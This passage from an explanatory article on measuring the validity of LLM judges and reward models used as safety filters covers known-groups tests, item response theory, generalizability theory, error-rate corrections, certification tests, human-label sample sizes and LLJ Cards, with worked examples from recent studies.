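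This is the smallest useful version of the matrix, because the preference model gives only one score. A fuller version would add a second pair of automated scores, such as those from a safety classifier and a dedicated helpfulness model.

### Real data on five properties

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports the kind of data the matrix needs. Twenty-five language models answered questionnaires about their own behaviour, then 151 people and three LLM judges rated the models' actual replies. All three methods covered the same five properties, including guardedness (caution and refusals), verbosity and responsiveness.

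The questionnaire was highly reliable, with coefficients of at least 0.93, but its average correlation with the human ratings was only 0.09. The judges' average correlation with the human ratings was higher, at 0.51, but ranged from 0.25 for deference to 0.63 for guardedness. A user therefore could not safely assume that a judge that rates one property well will rate another equally well.

The judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. The judges were apparently measuring length, while people also considered other things, such as unrequested extras.

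For responsiveness, the questionnaire agreed much better with the judges (0.53) than with people (0.18). A developer who checked one automated measure against the other would have concluded that both worked. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak (p = 0.04 in a single test of 25 models), but the example illustrates why the matrix needs at least one human measure.

Contreras's results also show a limit of Spearman's correction, which removes the expected effect of noise but not the uncertainty from a small sample. For verbosity, the correction raised the correlation between the questionnaire and human ratings from 0.40 to 0.71, mainly because the human ratings had a reliability of only 0.31. But the 95% confidence interval for the original correlation ran from −0.18 to 0.70.

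### Known-groups tests and differential item functioning

A known-groups test compares texts that ought to score differently. The developer could give the same dangerous requests to a chatbot with safety training and a copy without it, then score the replies with the preference model. If the preference model does not give the safety-trained chatbot's replies higher scores, it cannot serve as a safety filter.

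A pass is weaker evidence, because the groups may also differ in other ways. In the study by Bianchi and colleagues, for example, the safety-tuned chatbots may also have differed in writing style. The developer can reduce this risk by having one model write both sets of replies in the same style. Harmless requests are a useful control, because the two groups should score about the same on them.

Differential item functioning occurs when texts that should score the same do not. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes it as bias or ambiguity that affects one group and is unrelated to the underlying property. Testers look for it by matching texts on that property and then comparing the groups' scores.

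Suppose people have rated the safety of replies in two English dialects, and the filter passes 95% of the replies rated fully safe in one dialect but only 85% in the other. If the ratings are sound, the difference can't be explained by one dialect's replies being less safe. The overall pass rates for the two dialects would be less informative, because one set might contain more unsafe replies.

Matching is the difficult step because human raters may share the filter's bias against a dialect, in which case matching on their ratings would hide it. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* raises a related objection for multilingual benchmarks, where the language changes how well models perform and no neutral measure of ability exists. The experiment that scored the same reply under prompts with different demographic details avoided this problem because there were no different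 replies to match.

A broader requirement, measurement invariance, applies to any comparison of averages. *Position* (2025), a paper on giving human psychological tests to AI, calls it a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. For a safety score, a simple version of the underlying model is

score = a + b × safety + noise

The baseline a and the slope b must be the same for both groups. If two chatbots have different baselines, perhaps because one writes more warmly, their average scores can differ even when they are equally safe. If b is smaller for one of them, the score will understate that chatbot's improvements. People who rank chatbots by average reward on a leaderboard are assuming that a and b are the same for every chatbot.

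### Separating strict judges from difficult items

Item response theory models each answer to a test separately. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the probability that someone answers an item correctly as

P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

where θ is the person's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The many-facet version, as *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) explains, adds other influences on the score, such as the rater's severity. With severity s, the probability that a reply passes an item becomes σ(θ − b − s).

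This separates two kinds of disagreement. A judge that is equally strict about everything has a high s, which the user can correct for. No single adjustment will fix a judge that is strict only about certain items, because it is applying a different definition of the property.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) used this approach on LLM judges of hate speech. It added a term for each combination of judge and item, which is positive when the judge is more severe on that item than its general severity predicts. The largest disagreements with people suggested that the models took the rubric's severe items more literally than people did but applied the overall label "hate speech" more broadly, a pattern that a single agreement figure could not show.

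*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) applied the many-facet model to essay scoring, with every judge grading every essay several times. It also tested for halo effects, in which a general impression influences marks on separate criteria. A halo effect is a failure of discriminant validity and could make a judge's separate marks for safety and style nearly meaningless.

### Planning repeated measurements

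Generalizability theory divides the variation in scores among its sources. Some comes from real differences between the replies, and the rest from conditions that should not matter. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on ratings of language learners' writing, treats the wording of the judge's instructions, the choice of judge and repeated runs as such conditions. Once researchers have estimated how much variation each source contributes, they can predict how reliable a different design would be.

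For one judge that grades every reply under several wordings, a simplified formula is

reliability = V_reply / (V_reply + V_wording/w + V_run/(w × k))

V_reply is the variance between replies, V_wording is the variance that arises when a new wording reorders them, and V_run is the variance between runs. The judge uses w wordings and runs each one k times. With invented variances of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10, one run of one wording gives a reliability of 0.63. Ten runs of that wording raise it to only 0.70, whereas two runs of each of five wordings raise it to 0.91 with the same number of calls.

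A preference model has no instructions to reword and gives the same text the same score every time. A tester would instead vary the user's request, the training run and perhaps the base model, since reward models built on Llama and Gemma differ in the values they reward.

A scorer can be highly reliable under any of these designs and still measure the wrong property. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) analysed two human raters and seven AI raters separately, which is sensible because the AI raters could agree closely with each other and still differ from people.

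### Three statistics that can mislead

Some reliability statistics need only one set of verdicts and no human labels. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested three of them on 210 answers to science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was used to judge whether each answer contained each of the ten claims on its checklist. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew the correct verdict on every claim. The judge gave usable output for 180 answers, and 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong.

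The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, is high when answers that satisfy one item on a checklist tend to satisfy the others. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A scorer that made no mistakes would have got almost the same value, so 0.52 does not show that the judge was poor. In simulations that held the judge's error rate fixed, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the answers varied in quality.

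The other two statistics resemble measures of pass/fail accuracy. The dependability index compares answers' distances from the pass mark with the error in their scores. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten claims as a sample from a larger pool and estimates how often an answer's pass/fail result on the sample would match its result on the whole pool. The table gives both statistics for the judge and for a perfect scorer.

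| Claims needed to pass | Judge's actual accuracy | Dependability, judge | Dependability, perfect scorer | Livingston–Lewis, judge | Livingston–Lewis, perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.1% | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 92.8% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 90.0% | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 91.7% | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Both statistics are far below the judge's actual accuracy, and at some pass marks both are higher for the judge than for a scorer that makes no mistakes. They can be used to answer legitimate questions about the checklist, but not to determine how often the judge is right.

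Zhu recommends also calculating any such coefficient on the correct labels and reporting it beside the judge's. He also advises reporting the false acceptance and false rejection rates, which were much more informative here. The judge accepted 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected only 0.1% of those present, so a filter based on it would have been too lenient. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer can see which lines to rewrite.

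The experiment used one judge and artificial answers, and the 30 unusable outputs may have come from harder questions. The main argument does not depend on these details, because a single judge with a single prompt gives no variation for estimating the judge's own contribution.

Zhu extends the criticism to *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), although that paper does vary the judge's conditions by treating small changes to its prompt as test items. The paper takes a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that the model cannot serve as a judge, but reliability also depends on how much the texts differ in quality. A developer might therefore reject a good judge only because the replies used to test it were very similar in quality.

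### Correcting a rate for the scorer's mistakes

Developers often want to know what share of a chatbot's replies are unsafe. A scorer with a cutoff will miss some unsafe replies and flag some safe ones, so the share it flags is usually wrong. Its sensitivity is the share of unsafe replies it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe replies it passes. The observed rate is then

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

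*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate, which gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for disease screening in 1978:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the scorer flags 20% of replies and has a specificity of 0.9. If its sensitivity is 0.8, the true rate is 0.1/0.7, or 14.3%. If its sensitivity is 0.5, the true rate is 0.1/0.4, or 25%. The observed rate of 20% is therefore too high at a sensitivity of 0.8 and too low at 0.5.

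A developer therefore cannot apply error rates measured for one construct to another. A scorer might catch 80% of abusive replies but only 50% of replies with dangerous medical advice. Someone who used the first figure to correct results on the second task would report a rate of 14.3% when the true rate was 25%, and the corrected figure would look more trustworthy than the raw 20%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) showed that the formula still works when the true rate differs between the labelled sample and the new data, provided the judge treats correct and incorrect answers the same way in both. A new construct breaks this condition because the label "unsafe" now refers to different replies.

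They also derived a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 that marks 30% of answers as correct, an interval narrower than ten percentage points requires about 200 human labels. In a test on Chatbot Arena votes, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

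### Error rates that change from model to model

The formula can fail even when the construct stays the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers. Two LLM judges marked the answers, and Fiedler corrected the results in two ways. One method used error rates from a single labelled set for both models. The other, PPI++, used separate labels for each model and relied on the judge only as far as it improved the estimate.

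| Subject and judge | True lead of Gemma 3, in points | Raw verdicts | Shared error rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

Every comparison was worse with shared error rates than with no correction. In biology, sharing the rates turned Gemma 3's small lead into a large deficit, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. PPI++ correctly showed Gemma 3 ahead but exaggerated its lead.

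Fiedler traces the failure to Youden's J, the denominator of the correction formula. J equals sensitivity + specificity − 1. A J of 1 means a perfect judge, and 0 means its verdicts carry no information. For Mistral Large in biology, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mistake in the error rates.

He recommends publishing J for each model and the difference between them, all with confidence intervals, and weakening the conclusion when J is low or unstable. Passing these checks does not guarantee a correct result. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction still produced a false lead for Qwen.

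These were judgements of correctness, so the construct did not change. A developer who applies error rates measured on one construct to a different one has even less reason to expect them to hold.

### Certifying that a failure rate is low enough

A developer may only need to show that a model's unsafe replies are rarer than some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical test for this that uses a small set of human labels and a large set of judge verdicts. The test is designed to keep the chance of certifying an unsafe model at about 5%.

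The test converts the limit on the true rate of unsafe replies into a limit on the flagged rate, then lowers it to allow for uncertainty. For example, if a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, a model exactly at a limit of 10% unsafe replies would have 17% of its replies flagged (0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1). If the developer estimated the judge's error rates from 100 unsafe and 100 safe replies, and the judge then scored 10,000 more, the test would lower the limit on the flagged rate to about 12.5%. That corresponds to a true rate of about 3.5%, so a model with 6% unsafe replies would usually fail even though the limit is 10%.

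Almost all of the loss comes from uncertainty about the judge's false alarm rate. If the developer labelled 1,000 safe replies instead of 100, the pass mark would rise to about 15.3%, equivalent to a true rate of 7.6%. Collecting more verdicts from the judge would hardly help.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and SafeRLHF, a dataset of chatbot replies with safety labels. It kept the rate of false certifications near 5%. When the judge was good, it approved more of the safe models than a test using human labels alone, but when the judge was poor, human labels alone worked better. Methods from the same family as PPI++ usually did better than this method.

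The guarantee is approximate and may be inaccurate when failures are very rare or the labelled set is tiny. It also assumes that the human labels are right. Feng and colleagues describe subjective tasks such as safety as an unsolved case, because people disagree about them.

### How many human labels?

Developers who must pay for human labels to correct a scorer could instead estimate the rate directly from those labels. Lee and colleagues derived the condition under which a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% even in the most favourable case, where half the replies are unsafe. By their formula, both would need to be about 96% if the true rate were 5%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, another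 benchmark of chatbot replies.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes using the scorer to reduce the number of human labels instead of replacing them. The scorer rates every reply, people rate a random sample, and the estimate combines the two. Because the developer controls which replies people rate, the estimate remains valid even if the scorer is poor, though a poor scorer saves less labeling work.

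Rearranging Kim's formula gives the number of human ratings needed:

n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

N is the number of replies the scorer rates, n* is the number of human ratings that would have been enough without the scorer, and R² is the squared correlation between the scorer's ratings and people's ratings. With n* = 200, N = 2,000 and R² = 0.70, people need to rate only 65 replies. The number of human ratings needed never falls below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here, however many replies the scorer rates.

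The preference model in the invented matrix had a correlation of 0.35 with safety ratings, so its R² is about 0.12, and using it would reduce the 200 ratings to 178. For helpfulness, where its correlation was 0.60, the number would fall to 133. The formula therefore expresses the mismatch between the old construct and the new one as a number of additional ratings.

Researchers can also collect more human ratings for the replies where R² is lower. In one of Kim's examples, R² is 0.8 for half the replies and 0.3 for the other half. The design that needs the fewest ratings has people rate 33 replies from the first half and 61 from the second. But R² has to be estimated in a pilot study, and overestimating it makes the final sample too small.

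### Costs, and reuse without labels

A modest check can be cheap. Contreras collected 906 ratings from 151 raters and paid them $2.50 per session, or roughly $380 in total if each took part once. Safety ratings may cost far more if they need doctors or security specialists.

When a developer cannot get labels for the new property in time, an off-label score can still help choose which replies people should read first, since a mistake then wastes some of the readers' time but does not determine the result. Kim accepts fully replacing human ratings in low-stakes settings where the property is well defined, but not for safety or mental health.

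A provisional filter can also be reasonable if the alternative is no filter. The developer should keep a random sample of both passed and blocked replies, have people label it as soon as possible, and set a date for reviewing the filter. The sample needs to include passed replies because any that the filter should have blocked will be among them.

Publishing a rate without labels is harder to defend. Suppose the scorer flags 20% of replies, and the developer guesses that its sensitivity is between 0.5 and 0.8 and its specificity between 0.8 and 0.95. The true rate could then be between 0% and 33%. Reporting that range is honest and shows how uncertain the 20% estimate is.

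### LLJ Cards

Anyone who reuses a scorer also needs to record what they checked. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026) proposes a reporting format for LLM judges, with 45 questions on five cards. The cards cover the context of the evaluation, its criteria, a pilot study, the final judge and prompt, and the evaluation of the judge.

Some of the questions deal directly with reuse. Question 6 asks about the texts under evaluation, including whether they were collected for a different purpose. Question 16 asks whether the definitions of the criteria depend on the task and, if so, whether they have been validated in the new context. Others ask what harm a wrong result could cause and when the user will test the judge again.

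The pilot study is probably the most useful part. Chehbouni and colleagues recommend trying the judge on a small set of random and difficult cases, and listing what the judge must never do. For a safety filter, that list might include passing instructions for making a poison or blocking a suicide helpline number. The developer can test the judge on each item before paying for a full evaluation.

The cards include questions about the model's family, version, size and settings, but none about what its training labels recorded. Someone could complete all five cards for a preference model without noting that it was trained on preferences. Adding that question, and asking for the score's correlations with both the old and the new property, would make off-label use much easier to catch. Chehbouni and colleagues illustrate the cards with examples from summarisation, safety and data labelling. It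 is not yet known whether the cards improve evaluations in practice.

### Which methods researchers have tried

Most of the experience with these methods comes from LLM judges. The table summarises where published work appears to stand.

| Method | Reward models | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Kane's argument | Proposed | Proposed |
| Multitrait-multimethod matrix | Partly tried, through correlations among ArmoRM's scores and tests on several labelled properties | Partly tried, by Contreras |
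| Known-groups tests | Tried, by Bianchi and colleagues | Tried |
| Differential item functioning | Related test tried, with one reply under different demographic prompts | Related test described in *Rating the Raters* |
| Item response theory | Proposed | Tried on hate speech and essays |
| Generalizability theory | Proposed | Tried on essays and language learners' writing |
| Correction of error rates | Proposed | Tried, by Lee and colleagues and Fiedler |
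| LLJ Cards | Would need adapting | Proposed |

Mathematically, developers can apply the untried methods to reward models. The error-rate formula requires only yes/no verdicts, which developers can get by setting a cutoff on the reward model's score. A few hundred replies that people have rated for both safety and helpfulness would be enough to fill in a small matrix and get a first estimate of the error rates. Developers should choose the cutoff using a separate set of replies.
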